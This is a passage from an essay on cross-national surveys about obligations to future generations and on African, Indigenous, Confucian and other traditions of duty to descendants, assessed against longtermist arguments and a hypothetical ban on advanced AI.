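When researchers ask directly, most people in nearly every country surveyed say they owe something to future generations. They are less willing to help when they have to choose between future people and their own families, or when a government proposes to raise taxes. How far their answers support longtermism depends on exactly what they agreed to.

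### General agreement

*Responsibility to future generations* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) analyses Eurobarometer surveys of 109,513 Europeans in 34 countries between 2009 and 2011. Respondents were asked whether they agreed with a statement about reforming for the sake of future generations, even at some sacrifice now. A majority agreed in every country except Latvia, where 48% did. Agreement was below 60% in Lithuania and above 70% in the other 32 countries. People on the left and the right gave almost the same answers.

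People can easily agree with a statement that someone else has written. In European surveys from 1988 and 2008, the share of people who gave future generations as a reason for protecting the environment ranged from 25% to 79%. Some had to raise the idea themselves, while others could pick it from a list. Many people who would accept a duty to future generations probably don't think about it often.

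Earlier work by Martínez and Winter found wide support for legal protection of future people among Americans and English-speaking academics. In *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025), they report a survey of 2,938 members of the public in Australia, Canada, Chile, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey found wide support for giving future people more legal protection than they have now. Respondents also favoured giving some future people legal personhood and standing, so that courts could hear cases brought in their name.

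In some, but not all, scenarios about national or international lawmaking, respondents put the interests of future people ahead of those of people alive now. This is better evidence for longtermism than a wish for more protection for everyone, because respondents had to accept that some people would lose out. But the survey covered only ten countries, and all except South Africa belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. It included nobody from China, India or any Muslim-majority country, and it averaged fewer than 300 people per country.

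### Distrust of governments

People who accept a duty to future generations often oppose policies meant to fulfil it. To find out why, Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues surveyed 4,723 people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China in 2019 (*How Much Do We Value Future Generations?*, 2020). They asked how willing people would be to reduce their own standard of living so that people in the future could lead better lives. A majority in each country gave a score of 5 or more out of 10. Since 5 is the midpoint, these majorities include people who were undecided.

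The researchers then asked each person about a policy to reduce either global warming or the national debt. They told some people, chosen at random, that the government would raise taxes to do it. In this table, support for a policy runs from 0 to 10, and a "typical step" is one standard deviation:

| | Sweden | Spain | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care about future people (5 or more out of 10) | 74% | 83% | 54% | 95% |
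| Trust major institutions (average of 5 or more out of 10) | 47% | 52% | 32% | 87% |
| Difference in support for each typical step up in concern | +0.98 | +0.84 | +0.66 | +0.43 |
| Difference in support for each typical step up in trust | +1.00 | +0.53 | +0.61 | +0.76 |
| Effect of mentioning higher taxes | −0.91 | −1.10 | −0.67 | −0.25 |

In the four countries combined, trust in institutions such as parliament and the news media predicted support about as well as concern for future people did. For example, a shopkeeper in Seoul who would gladly live on less for the sake of people in 2150 would still oppose a tax to help them if she expected politicians to waste the money. Anyone who looked only at her vote would wrongly conclude that she didn't care about future people.

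Some people may also doubt that a policy will work partly because they don't want to pay for it. Researchers randomly chose some people to hear a question about taxes. Hearing it made them less confident later that government policies would help future generations, even when those policies had nothing to do with tax.

In all four countries, people who expected living standards to rise were more willing to make sacrifices for future generations, even though they expected those generations to be richer than themselves. Fairbrother and colleagues suggest that optimists are more confident that a sacrifice will achieve something. If so, supporters of an AI treaty would gain little by persuading people that future lives matter, because most people already think so. People would want to know whether its inspectors could do their job.

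The researchers warn against reading much into differences between the four countries, because people may understand translated questions differently. The Chinese figures need particular care, since some respondents may have hesitated to criticise their institutions to a polling company.

### How much concern, and for how many generations

Few of these questions made people weigh future generations against anyone they love. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025), in *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, did this by asking 5,605 people in Argentina, Australia, the Philippines, South Africa and the United Kingdom to divide 100 points of moral concern among family and friends, strangers and people in need, nature, and future generations. On average, people gave future generations about 10 points.

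Before dividing their points, about half of the participants worked through MacAskill's example of the broken bottle. They read that harm is harm whenever it occurs and that future lives are worth as much as ours, then wrote about what they could do to help. On average, this led participants to give future generations one more point, mostly by giving less to family and friends. The effect was statistically significant in three of the five countries.

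The exercise had a larger effect on a questionnaire that required no such choice, where average scores for concern about future generations rose by about 8%. Participants had just read that protecting future people was their moral responsibility, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Even if every change was sincere, MacAskill's argument did much more to increase agreement with longtermist statements than to shift participants' concern away from their families.

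Most research on how far into the future people's moral concern extends has been done in the United States. *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*, by Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, reports five studies of 3,876 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One study asked how many future generations people should consider when making collective decisions, counting 25 years as a generation. Most participants belonged to a group whose average answer was about nine generations, or 225 years. In another study, the equivalent group thought governments should consider about eight.

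These averages probably overstate the typical horizon. The answers varied so widely (the standard deviation was about 17 generations) that a few very high numbers must have pulled the averages up. The question also began by telling people that most of humanity shares an obligation to protect the world for future generations, which probably discouraged them from answering "none".

A different method produced a similar figure. Participants placed the present generation and each of the next 50 in one of four zones of moral concern: the inner circle, the outer circle, the fringes, or outside. On average, most people kept the first seven generations within the outer circle and put the eighth at the fringes. The researchers compare this with the Haudenosaunee principle of considering the seventh generation.

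In 2026 two of the same researchers described a newer survey in The Conversation. In a sample roughly matched to the US population, Americans extended at least some moral concern to about 28 generations, or 700 years. They thought society and government should consider 16 or 17 generations. The horizon is longer here partly because even slight concern counted.

All these horizons reach into the far future as Greaves and MacAskill define it, but even 700 years is less than a thousandth of the million years in MacAskill's subtitle. Someone with a horizon of 700 years could care deeply about preventing a permanent AI dictatorship because it would oppress the next 28 generations, but the lives it would ruin after that would give her no further reason to prevent it.

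A minority of Americans seem to care equally about all future generations. Law, Syropoulos and their co-authors estimate that 20–25% of respondents are strongly concerned about people in the near future and no less concerned about people much further away. This group made up 16–23% of participants in the three of their studies that reported its results separately. Law, Young and Syropoulos give a wider range of 3–20%.

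It would be misleading to say on this basis that up to a quarter of respondents hold longtermist beliefs. The estimates come from American samples, often recruited online, and nobody knows what the share is in Nigeria or Indonesia. The questionnaire also measures whether concern fades with distance in time, not whether people put the future ahead of the present, so a person could get the highest score and still want to spend this year's aid budget on malaria.

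Americans also underestimate how far into the future other Americans' concern extends. A separate group in the newer survey guessed that the average American's concern extended about 21 generations, but the actual average was about 28. People who think that hardly anyone shares their view tend to keep quiet about it, which could weaken the sociological legitimacy of a policy that most people would privately accept.

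### Twelve principles in seven countries

People who want to protect future generations can disagree about why. For *Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice*, Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,619 people online between November 2024 and January 2025 about which reasons they accept. Roughly 500 people came from each of seven countries, made up of three rich democracies (France, Japan and the United States) and four countries that the researchers call emerging economies (China, India, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates).

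The researchers took most of their twelve principles from Western political philosophy. They added two from moral psychology, about authority and purity, because they thought the philosophers' list might neglect non-Western traditions. Respondents saw each principle in plain language and said how appropriate it was. The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 6, with 3 meaning "cannot decide" and 5 meaning "appropriate". Later, they asked which principles would be persuasive if a government used them to defend a ban on a technology such as AI. These are the results for all seven countries together:

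| Principle | Average rating | Persuasive for the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Keep nature and society clean for future people | 5.21 | 29.5% |
| Avoid harming future people | 5.10 | 35.9% |
| Make sure our actions do not end humanity and civilisation | 5.06 | 32.9% |
| Love future generations and promote their well-being | 5.06 | 25.2% |
| Develop and pass on what we inherited from our ancestors | 5.04 | 30.4% |
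| Treat present and future people as one community | 5.02 | 26.2% |
| Act so that future people will think we acted rightly | 4.91 | 25.6% |
| Ensure that future people have a satisfactory level of well-being | 4.90 | 24.7% |
| Look after nature and society on behalf of a higher authority | 4.87 | 27.8% |
| Maximise the total well-being of present and future people | 4.84 | 23.6% |
| Do not disadvantage future people without good reason | 4.75 | 29.9% |
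| Make future people as well off as we are | 4.71 | 21.7% |

On average, respondents in every country rated every principle close to "somewhat appropriate" or higher. The lowest rating was 3.97, for equal well-being in Japan. But the principles can conflict. Maximising total well-being might require today's poor to save a little to make their much richer descendants richer still, while equality would forbid it. Respondents rated the principles one at a time, so they didn't have to consider such conflicts.

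The most important comparison for longtermism is between the principles of avoiding humanity's end and maximising total well-being. The first supports the main longtermist aim for AI. It covers only extinction that we cause ourselves, which would exclude an asteroid strike but include a disaster caused by our own machines. The second is the moral theory that critics most often attribute to longtermists. It requires much more, because a government that had made humanity safe would still have to keep increasing total happiness, perhaps by filling other planets with people.

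| | Rating: avoid humanity's end | Rating: maximise total well-being | Ban: avoid humanity's end | Ban: maximise total well-being | Ban: no principle persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.91 | 4.65 | 26.3% | 20.4% | 17.4% |
| France | 5.01 | 4.66 | 31.7% | 17.0% | 15.5% |
| Japan | 4.60 | 4.19 | 32.4% | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| China | 5.21 | 4.86 | 36.7% | 26.5% | 7.0% |
| India | 5.13 | 5.17 | 35.6% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
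| UAE | 5.25 | 5.17 | 33.1% | 26.4% | 6.3% |
| South Africa | 5.27 | 5.07 | 34.1% | 28.4% | 11.4% |

People rated avoiding humanity's end above maximising total well-being in every country except India, where total well-being came out ahead by 0.04 points on average. With about 500 respondents, so small a gap could easily be chance. The median Indian ratings also reverse the order, with 6 for avoiding humanity's end and 5 for total well-being. India's result therefore shows that people there approved of the two principles about equally, not that they are unusually utilitarian. People in Japan and France clearly preferred avoiding humanity's end.

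Hiromitsu and colleagues propose that people's views on future generations have two layers. The first, which they call Survival Justice, includes avoiding harm, keeping the world clean and preventing humanity's end, and they consider it a core shared across cultures. The second, Distributive Justice, concerns how to divide benefits and burdens between generations and what gives such rules their authority. They think its importance depends more on a society's circumstances.

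The ratings fit this idea only loosely. Average ratings for the survival principles were slightly higher than for the distributive ones (5.02 against 4.87) and varied less between countries. But the grouping is weakly supported. When the researchers looked for principles that the same people tended to rate alike, they found no stable pattern in the full sample. They then analysed separate groups by country and age, eight of which gave usable results. Maximising total well-being fell under survival in four of these groups and under distribution in the other four. The ratings of individual principles are therefore safer evidence than the two themes.

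### A ban on AI

The question about a ban is the most relevant to AI policy. Respondents had to imagine that their country was the only one in the world and assume that an advanced technology, "e.g., artificial intelligence or nuclear technology", would benefit people now but negatively affect future people. In this scenario, the government had proposed to ban the technology's development, and respondents selected every principle they found persuasive as a defence of the ban.

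Avoiding harm was the most popular choice, at 35.9%, followed by avoiding humanity's end at 32.9%. Only 23.6% chose total well-being, making it the second least persuasive of the twelve. In this scenario, even Indians chose avoiding humanity's end slightly more often than total well-being, and people in Japan chose it more than two and a half times as often.

People found it more persuasive that a technology might harm or end humanity than that a ban might maximise well-being across all generations, so longtermists who want to restrict AI may be more persuasive if they emphasise the first argument. But neither principle had majority support in any country. The highest support was 40.4%, in India, for avoiding harm.

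A low figure doesn't mean that everyone else rejected the principle, since people ticked only about three of the twelve on average and may have stopped once they had found a few they liked. The researchers also never asked whether people would support the ban, so a high figure doesn't show that they wanted it. A man in Lyon could think that avoiding harm is the best argument for banning AI and still vote against a ban because he needs the technology for his work.

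Overall, 11.2% found no principle persuasive. These people weren't indifferent to the future, since at least half of them rated all twelve principles 4 or more. Hiromitsu and colleagues conclude that people resist the policy rather than the moral principle behind it. They have fairly good evidence for this on climate change, where 18.1% of the unpersuaded mentioned taxes when explaining their answer, compared with 2.6% of the others. On the technology ban, only 4.2% of the unpersuaded mentioned bans or prohibition, so most of them must have had other reasons or not explained themselves.

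The scenario also removed the questions that make AI policy hard. Respondents didn't have to judge whether AI would harm future people, because the researchers told them it would. The imagined world had only one country, so they didn't have to consider whether a rival would build the technology anyway or whether a rich state would impose a ban on a poor one. Respondents who were thinking of nuclear weapons may also have found different reasons persuasive from those who were thinking of chatbots. The results show which reasons people would find persuasive if they already accepted that AI would harm future people, but longtermists and their critics disagree about whether it will.

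### Why emerging economies score so high

People in India, the UAE and South Africa rated nearly every principle higher than people in the United States, France and Japan did. In the points experiment, Law and colleagues also found more concern for future generations in the Philippines and Argentina than in Australia and the United Kingdom. But in the comparison of 144 countries, poorer countries tended to score lower on both long-term orientation and intergenerational solidarity.

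These results can all be correct, because the solidarity index measures what happens in a country rather than what its people say. A teacher in Johannesburg may think that we must not harm future people, but she doesn't decide which power stations her country builds.

The samples were also unusually educated and urban. In the survey by Hiromitsu and colleagues, 85% of Chinese respondents, 83% of Indians and 80% of people in the UAE had at least a college degree, compared with 33% of Americans. Between 83% and 92% of respondents in those three countries lived in cities. After the researchers adjusted for age, education and urban residence, India, the UAE and South Africa still scored about 0.4 to 0.5 points above the United States on the survival principles. But the adjustment can't make up for the missing opinions of people who hardly appear in the data, such as poor farmers in India or people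 65 and older in China and the UAE, where only two respondents in each country were that old.

South Africa's ratings were among the highest, but they are harder to explain in this way because fewer than half of its respondents lived in cities and only half had degrees.

Some of the difference probably comes from how people answer surveys. In the technology scenario, Indian respondents ticked an average of about 4.2 principles and Americans about 2.6. People who tick many principles and give high ratings will seem to care more about every principle, including ones that conflict. How people within a country rank the principles is therefore more informative than the gap in scores between countries.

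Hiromitsu and colleagues suggest that people in growing societies want both to secure the future and to share out its benefits, while people in ageing or shrinking ones concentrate on avoiding collapse. Japan fits this well. Its respondents rated the survival principles 0.4 points above the distributive ones, after adjustment for age, and France had the next largest gap, at about 0.2. But seven countries are too few to test a theory about stages of development, and the UAE, which the researchers count as emerging, is already rich.

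Optimism could produce the same pattern. In the four countries Fairbrother and colleagues studied, South Koreans and Chinese more often expected living standards to rise than to fall, while Swedes and Spaniards more often expected them to fall. A young professional in Mumbai whose family's life has improved may naturally think about leaving something better to the next generation.

The high ratings count against the idea that a duty to future generations appeals only to Westerners. People in India, the UAE and South Africa accepted it at least as readily as Americans did, even if the way they answer surveys exaggerates the difference. But none of this shows that poor people care more about the future than rich people do. Within Europe, people who placed themselves higher on the social ladder were slightly more willing to accept sacrifices.

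### Which premises the answers support

The first longtermist premise is that people count equally whenever they live. Most people clearly accept that future people count. It is harder to tell whether they think future people count equally, since they don't treat everyone alive today equally either. When Law, Young and Syropoulos gave Americans 100 points to divide, those who were not given an exercise to do first gave about 66 to family and friends, 11 to strangers and people in need, about 15 to nature, and no more than 9 to future generations. These Americans seem to have treated future people much as they treated living strangers. Longtermists can accept this, because someone can favour her own children without thinking that a stranger's life matters less if it comes later.

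Time itself also seems to matter to most people, though, because their concern shrinks with each generation, even between the eighth and the thirtieth, who are equally strangers to them. The chance that humanity will die out doesn't seem to explain this, since most people's concern still faded when researchers told them to assume humanity would survive and asked about people living 1,000 or even a million years from now. So the surveys support a weaker version of the first premise, that future people matter a good deal, but not that they matter as much as people alive today, which longtermists need for their largest numbers.

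The second premise, that the future may hold vastly more people than the present, is a prediction, so surveys of moral views can't settle it. They can show whether people think more lives would be better. Fairbrother and colleagues asked whether people favoured increasing the world's population. With no further information given, the expected answer for someone with average levels of concern and trust ranged from 4.2 out of 10 in Sweden to 6.0 in China.

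Support rose by about 0.7 points in Sweden and 0.4 in Spain and China when the researchers pointed out that more people would get the chance to live. In South Korea this made no clear difference. People evidently hadn't thought much about the value of extra lives, and weren't enthusiastic once they did. This weakens any claim that the public shares the longtermist reason for thinking extinction so bad, which is that it would prevent trillions of lives. It doesn't undermine the case for preventing extinction, because someone who wants fewer people on a crowded planet can still be horrified by extinction.

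These surveys provide hardly any support for the third premise, that choices about AI now can predictably affect the distant future. Hiromitsu and colleagues told respondents to assume that the technology would harm future people, so the answers aren't evidence that respondents believe it would. Fairbrother and colleagues asked people how confident they were that policies on warming and debt would improve future lives, and found only middling confidence. People would have even more reason to doubt predictions about AI, since scientists understand its long-term effects much less well than those of carbon dioxide.

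The best support for the conclusion that effects on the far future deserve priority comes from the ten-country survey, in which people sometimes put future interests first. Elsewhere, people gave the future a modest share of their concern, and total well-being, the principle that leads most directly to strong longtermism, was one of the least persuasive reasons for a ban. MacAskill's definition of longtermism requires only that the future be a key priority, which many of these respondents might accept.

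A government that wanted to restrict dangerous AI could win more support by appealing to the duty not to harm future people. This duty's average rating was at least 4.65 in all seven countries, so it plausibly meets even the consensus version of public justification. The government would still be wise to offer other reasons. People in France found keeping the world clean for future generations slightly more persuasive, and in China as many people chose avoiding humanity's end as chose avoiding harm. In India, 36% were persuaded by the idea that a higher authority has entrusted nature and society to our care, which is closer to religious teaching than to the longtermist argument.

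## African and Indigenous traditions on duties to descendants

Surveys can show that people in many countries feel they owe something to later generations, but they show little about how those people would justify it. Philosophers who write about African and Indigenous traditions have developed several arguments for this duty. Many of these arguments start from what the living received from their ancestors, whereas longtermists start from how many people may live in the future. This difference affects how much of longtermism the traditions can support.

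"African" and "Indigenous" each cover many peoples. Morgan and Okyere-Manu, who write about the place of ancestors, take most of their examples from the traditional Akan people of Ghana, though they don't limit their conclusions to the Akan. A philosopher's account of a tradition may also differ from what most of its members think or do. Gyekye, who wrote about Akan thought, held that people express moral ideas most clearly in how they live, for example in whether they care for one another in times of need.

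### The argument from ancestral trust

Many African traditions count the dead and the unborn as members of the community along with the living. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu wrote that no duty to the ancestors is more pressing than keeping the land in good shape for posterity. He added that a traditional African would be baffled to hear Western philosophers debate whether the unborn have rights at all. Nyamudo (2026), in *Moral Duties Towards Future Generations*, quotes him and also draws on the philosopher Kevin Behrens, who bases duties to descendants on gratitude to ancestors. Their ideas fit together into an argument:

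1. The land belongs to all generations, so the living hold it in trust.
2. Earlier generations looked after it and passed it on, along with the society that the living depend on.
3. The living owe them gratitude for this.
4. The living cannot repay the dead directly.
5. Their gratitude would be hollow unless they treated later generations as kindly as earlier ones treated them.
6. So the living owe it to their predecessors to pass on the land and the society in good condition.

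This argument largely avoids the non-identity problem, which arises because our choices also affect who will be born. If the living owe the duty to their predecessors, they can violate it no matter who is born later. A man who promised his dying mother he would keep her orchard alive breaks his promise if he cuts it down, even if he has no idea who would have eaten the fruit.

Gratitude to ancestors would not be enough on its own to establish duties to descendants. If a neighbour feeds you for a month and then dies, you should be grateful, but you don't obviously owe a month of meals to anyone else. A family whose grandparents sold the topsoil may also feel they have little to be grateful for. The idea of a trust helps with both difficulties. A trustee has to pass the property on whether or not she likes the people who left it to her, and she can't excuse her own neglect by pointing to theirs.

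People who regard land as private property may not see themselves as its trustees. Mbonda (2022), in *Thoughts on our Obligations to Future Generations*, gives a religious reason why they should. In African tradition, he says, the earth is a gift from God that belongs to the whole community, and each generation must preserve it so that the next can "live on the land and live off the land". He also lists culture and wealth among the things generations owe one another.

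African philosophers disagree about whether duties to descendants need a religious basis. John Mbiti described rain as a mystical link between past, present and future generations. Nyamudo prefers a secular explanation, based on the fact that communities last for a long time and create their own new members. Agada defends Wiredu's humanism against Molefe, who thinks a secular ethic misses the spiritual side of the African view of reality. A government could more easily justify a policy to all its citizens with the secular version, but people who make offerings to their ancestors may feel it omits their main reason for looking after the land.

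### Ubuntu and the dignity of the unborn

Ubuntu, an ethic common in southern Africa, holds that a person is a person through other persons. Thaddeus Metz, one of its leading interpreters, argues that a communal relationship consists of sharing a way of life with others and caring about their quality of life. It is hard to share a way of life with someone who will be born in 300 years, but one can still care how well they will live.

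Nyamudo argues that the unborn have the same dignity as the living, both because they belong to the community and because they already influence what it does, as when expectant parents choose names and set aside clothes. The argument from influence is weak, because people also prepare for things that never happen. A couple might furnish a nursery for a child they never conceive, and nobody would say that this child had dignity.

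Nyamudo also considers an objection from within African philosophy. Several philosophers hold that people achieve personhood through good conduct, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person* describes degrees of it. People who don't exist yet have done nothing to earn personhood. Nyamudo replies that dignity is inherent and that the unborn are part of potential relationships. A simpler reply is that newborn babies haven't earned personhood either, and almost everyone agrees they have a claim to care.

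### The seventh generation

The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois Confederacy, originally united five nations in north-eastern North America under the Great Law of Peace. According to the Times Colonist's *Protecting our children seven generations ahead*, the Haudenosaunee chief Oren Lyons says that a spiritual being called the Peacemaker ended a period of war among the nations about a thousand years ago. The Peacemaker told their leaders not to think of themselves, their families or even their own generation: "Make your decisions on behalf of the seventh generation coming." Lyons (2008) opened his talk, *Looking Toward the Seventh Generation*, by saying that his people's instructions were to give thanks.

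The written Great Law is less specific. World History Commons' *The Constitution of the Iroquois Nations* describes it as a transcription of oral histories and traditions, with 117 clauses. In the version archaeologist Arthur Parker published in 1916, leaders must keep the present and coming generations in view, including "the unborn of the future nation", a phrase that New Zealand Geographic's *Uncle Tangaroa and the mokopuna* quotes. The passage doesn't say how many generations. The number seven appears in it as how many spans thick a leader's skin should be, so that he can withstand anger and criticism.

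*Seventh Generation Sustainability*, a sceptical post from the National Association of Scholars, examines the origin of a popular version of the seventh-generation principle, which asks people to consider the seventh generation "in every deliberation". The only source the writer found cited for it was a Mr Hollender. Jeffrey Hollender co-founded Seventh Generation, a company that sells household products. The writer suspects that the principle is a modern myth.

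He may be right about the popular wording, but the passage about the unborn was in print decades before the company existed. A written version records only some of what people said, so the missing number doesn't prove that Lyons's account is recent, and the number's age remains uncertain. For sociological legitimacy, it matters more that Haudenosaunee leaders teach the principle today.

The Haudenosaunee have not always lived up to their duties. In *Against Crisis Epistemology*, the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte (2020) quotes Mary Arquette's account of how the Haudenosaunee, under pressure from colonial powers, overhunted beavers and other animals during the fur trade. She says they still have a special obligation to make amends to those animals.

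### Māori guardianship

Māori philosophy places everything within whakapapa, which is often translated as genealogy but literally means "to place in layers". *Indigenous Philosophy and Intergenerational Justice* (Watene, 2022) describes it as a system of relationships that goes back to the origins of the universe and forward as far as anyone can imagine. It includes land, rivers, animals and knowledge as well as people. The Māori word *whenua* means both land and placenta.

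Kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, is the set of responsibilities Māori communities have for keeping these relationships healthy. One of its tools is the rāhui, a temporary restriction such as closing a fishing ground until the fish recover. The tribal community Te Kawerau ā Maki restricted access to the Waitākere forest to stop the spread of a disease that was killing kauri trees. Guardianship can also take a permanent legal form, as in a 2014 New Zealand law that gave rights to the forested area of Te Urewera.

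In a Pacific saying, people walk backwards into the future because they can see the past but not what is coming. Watene takes this as a reason to look to the past for guidance and to keep policies flexible. Someone who thinks this way would probably be wary of the third longtermist premise, that choices now can predictably affect the distant future. But they could still close a fishing ground if they saw the fish disappearing.

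Watene also disputes the common picture of future people as powerless. The living hope for a world they will never see, and they depend on their descendants to carry those hopes forward and decide how to remember them. This dependence gives future people power over the living, but only over those who care how they will be remembered.

### How far duties reach and to whom

Some of these duties extend as far into the future as any longtermist's. Mbonda says that in the dominant African view the chain of generations has no end. He feels as obligated to unborn grandchildren as to living ones, although his immediate duties are mainly to the living. This comes close to the longtermist premise that people count equally whenever they live, and it goes further than most survey respondents did. Behrens likewise wants each generation to ensure that people can meet their basic needs "into the indefinite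 future".

Seven generations of 25 years come to 175 years, which is short on a million-year view. But the horizon moves forward with each generation, so the principle could protect people indefinitely as long as each generation followed it. It would fail where harm arrives late and people can prevent it only at the start. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste in containers that will leak after 400 years. No generation would have to consider the leak until 225 years after the burial, and by then people might have forgotten where the waste was. The passage in the written Great Law sets no fixed number of generations, so it would require the government to consider the leak before burying the waste.

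The traditions are less clear about whether strangers' descendants count equally. Mbonda's examples are his own grandchildren and a community's land. Parker's text refers to the future nation. Nyamudo includes everyone in "our human community" and insists that a person's worth doesn't depend on race or wealth. But his explanation that communities create their own future members gives people in Pretoria a clearer duty to those who will live there in 2300 than to those who will live in Lima.

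Whakapapa connects everyone, but particular communities act as guardians of particular places. A Māori tribe might therefore have much stronger duties to its own harbour than to one in Norway, while hoping that Norwegians look after theirs. This division of labour could protect everyone's descendants from local harms, but it would work less well against a danger that crosses borders, since no single community would be responsible for it.

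Even a strong preference for one's own descendants can benefit other people's descendants too. Anyone alive seven generations from now will have up to 128 ancestors in the present generation, so a woman who protects one of her descendants in that generation also protects a descendant of up to 127 other people now alive. If people keep marrying across clans and countries, many of those people will be strangers to her. The Haudenosaunee also used agreements to widen their circle, first uniting nations that had been at war and then admitting the Tuscarora in the early eighteenth century.

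### More people and urgent needs

None of these arguments requires the view that a larger future population is better in itself. The benefits that Greaves and MacAskill estimate grow in proportion to the number of future people. A trustee's duty to pass on a forest in good condition hardly changes with that number, although she might need to look after the forest more carefully if more people would depend on it.

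The trust argument still gives a strong reason to prevent human extinction. Mbonda says that each generation must avoid breaking the chain. A generation that let humanity die out would betray everyone who had kept the chain going. But this reason doesn't get stronger as the number of possible future lives grows, so it can't justify the almost unlimited sacrifices that strong longtermism might.

The clearest discussion of population concerns South Africa. The philosopher Malcolm de Roubaix thinks small families are ideal because large families and poverty often go together. Phila Msimang replies that the ethics of having children should not depend on income. Nyamudo sides with Msimang and argues that the state should not discourage poor people from having children, because that would disrespect their freedom and dignity. He doesn't argue that extra births make the world better. He cites a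 forecast that Africa's population will reach 2.2 billion by 2054, and he worries about whether everyone will be able to afford a home. He thinks conserving land for future generations is not enough if poor people's descendants can't afford to live on it.

Nyamudo also asks what a government should do if it has saved gold for future generations and a storm then destroys many of its citizens' houses. He thinks that under ubuntu it should spend the gold on the people who lost their homes, because they could die now, while the danger to future people is only probable, and the government can save more gold later.

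These reasons apply less well to extinction because humanity, unlike a government's gold, can't be replaced. If the government needed the gold to pay for the only defence against an asteroid due in 50 years, the storm victims' own children could die if it spent the gold on houses instead.

Nyamudo doesn't want governments to ignore the future until they have ended poverty either, since even the United States has not managed that. He borrows a story from the philosopher Clark Wolf about Thomas, who lives alone on an island with a renewable resource and knows that others will arrive one by one after his death. Thomas could live comfortably by using the resource sustainably, but he uses it up to live even better, and nobody who comes after him can survive. Nyamudo calls this selfish. On his view, people alive now can put their own emergencies ahead of the future, but not their extra comfort.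 A poor country could refuse to pay for a distant benefit after a flood on these grounds, but a rich country usually could not.

Other traditions balance the interests of living people and their descendants differently. The Peacemaker's instruction is probably better read as a warning to leaders against self-interest than as a literal command to put the seventh generation first, since in Parker's version he also tells them to consider the present generation. Under a rāhui, living people give something up, but only for a time, and the community that makes the rule also bears much of the burden.

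### Catastrophes that have already happened

Longtermists usually speak of catastrophe as a future possibility. Whyte, in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, argues that many Indigenous peoples have already been through what others fear from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and the destruction of their cultures. In the nineteenth century, the United States forced some Potawatomi people to move from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains, where they had to adjust quickly to a different climate and different plants and animals. Whyte thinks their ancestors would have seen the present as a dystopia.

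*Against Crisis Epistemology* identifies two assumptions that people often make when they announce a crisis. One is that the crisis is unprecedented, which lets them forget earlier injustices and what the victims learned from them. The other is that it is urgent, which makes harm to others seem regrettable but acceptable. In the 1950s, for example, an American dam flooded Celilo Falls, a major Indigenous fishery. A senator thanked "our Indian friends" for their "great donation", by which he meant giving up the only way of life some of them knew.

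Efforts to protect the future have caused similar harm. Whyte quotes a report by Victoria Tauli-Corpuz and Aqqaluk Lynge about Mount Elgon in Uganda, where a Dutch foundation and the Uganda Wildlife Authority planted trees to offset emissions from power companies in the Netherlands. The authority violently forced the Indigenous Benet people off the land, and park rangers killed more than 50 people in 2004. The project that harmed the Benet was supposed to benefit the whole world, including its future generations.

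Human extinction would differ from the history Whyte describes because nobody would be left to rebuild. The Potawatomi survived their removal, and their descendants can still ask what their ancestors would have wanted. A longtermist can therefore accept Whyte's history in full and still think that extinction would be a far greater loss.

Whyte's argument is a stronger objection to the idea that existential risks should come before other catastrophes. A people can lose its land and its language without any noticeable change in humanity's long-term prospects, so its destruction would not count as an existential catastrophe. Someone whose people has been through this could reasonably doubt that a policy to protect "humanity" would protect them. They might also object to a policy that aimed mainly to preserve the world as it is. Whyte says many Indigenous peoples are trying to move beyond the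 present because oppression has shaped it.

Whyte wants people to respond to danger through kinship, by which he means relationships of care, consent and reciprocity. One example is the Menominee, whose reservation in the Great Lakes region is about a fiftieth the size of the area they once used. In the nineteenth century they set up a timber business that treats their forest as a relative with its own needs, and the business still supports them. Whyte thinks they may have considered what later generations would value about the forest besides income.

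But kinship takes a long time to build, and Whyte admits that ecological problems may not be solved in the meantime. This is a serious weakness if a danger that could kill everyone is close, because nobody would be left to repair relationships. Watene is more willing to speak of urgency. She thinks restoring the natural world will probably require temporary global restrictions modelled on the rāhui, and fair treatment for the communities they affect.

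The rāhui suggests that people can act quickly without repeating the injustices Whyte describes. A Māori community can close its own forest at short notice because the people who decide have authority there and share in the hardship. No institution has that standing with all the world's peoples. Before accepting a worldwide restriction, people who lost their fishery or land to others' response to an emergency could fairly ask for a say in the decision and protection from its worst harms.

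## Confucian, Buddhist, Hindu and Islamic traditions on duties to descendants

Confucian and Hindu thinkers connect what people owe their descendants with what they owe their ancestors, much as the argument from ancestral trust does in African philosophy. Buddhists start from the suffering of all beings, and Muslims from a responsibility that God entrusted to humanity. How far these traditions support longtermism depends partly on how far ahead their duties reach, whether all descendants count equally, whether a larger population is considered better in itself, and whether the far future may outrank urgent need now.

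In *Why Approach Intergenerational Justice from Intercultural Philosophy?*, Abe, Fritsch and Wenning (2024) introduce a volume of essays that includes four chapters on Confucianism and Daoism. They think Western theories tend to divide generations too sharply, while many other traditions regard people as members of communities that last across generations. They want environmental agreements to rest on an overlapping consensus between cultures, not just on self-interest.

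### Confucian gratitude

Confucian ethics begins with parents and children. Hourdequin and Wong (2021), in *Confucianism and Intergenerational Ethics*, extend it to people not yet born. They argue that parents, teachers and admired figures from the past help make us good. We owe them gratitude but often can't do the same for them, so we pass their influence on to those who come after us. In this version, the inheritance is mainly good conduct rather than land.

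James Miller, who wrote the volume's chapter on Daoism, doubts that Confucianism can motivate people to care about the distant future, since it mostly emphasises what descendants owe their ancestors. But one of those duties is to have descendants. Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE, said there are three ways to be a bad son, and the worst is to have no descendants. If humanity died out, everyone then alive would have failed their ancestors in this way.

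Confucians also have a more cosmic reason to want humanity to continue. *What Is the Meaning of Reproduction for Individuals* (2025) discusses *shengsheng*, a term from the ancient Book of Changes for the constant creation of life. The Tang dynasty scholar Kong Yingda thought heaven and earth deserved praise because they give life continually, not just once. The article interprets this as including a preference for human prosperity.

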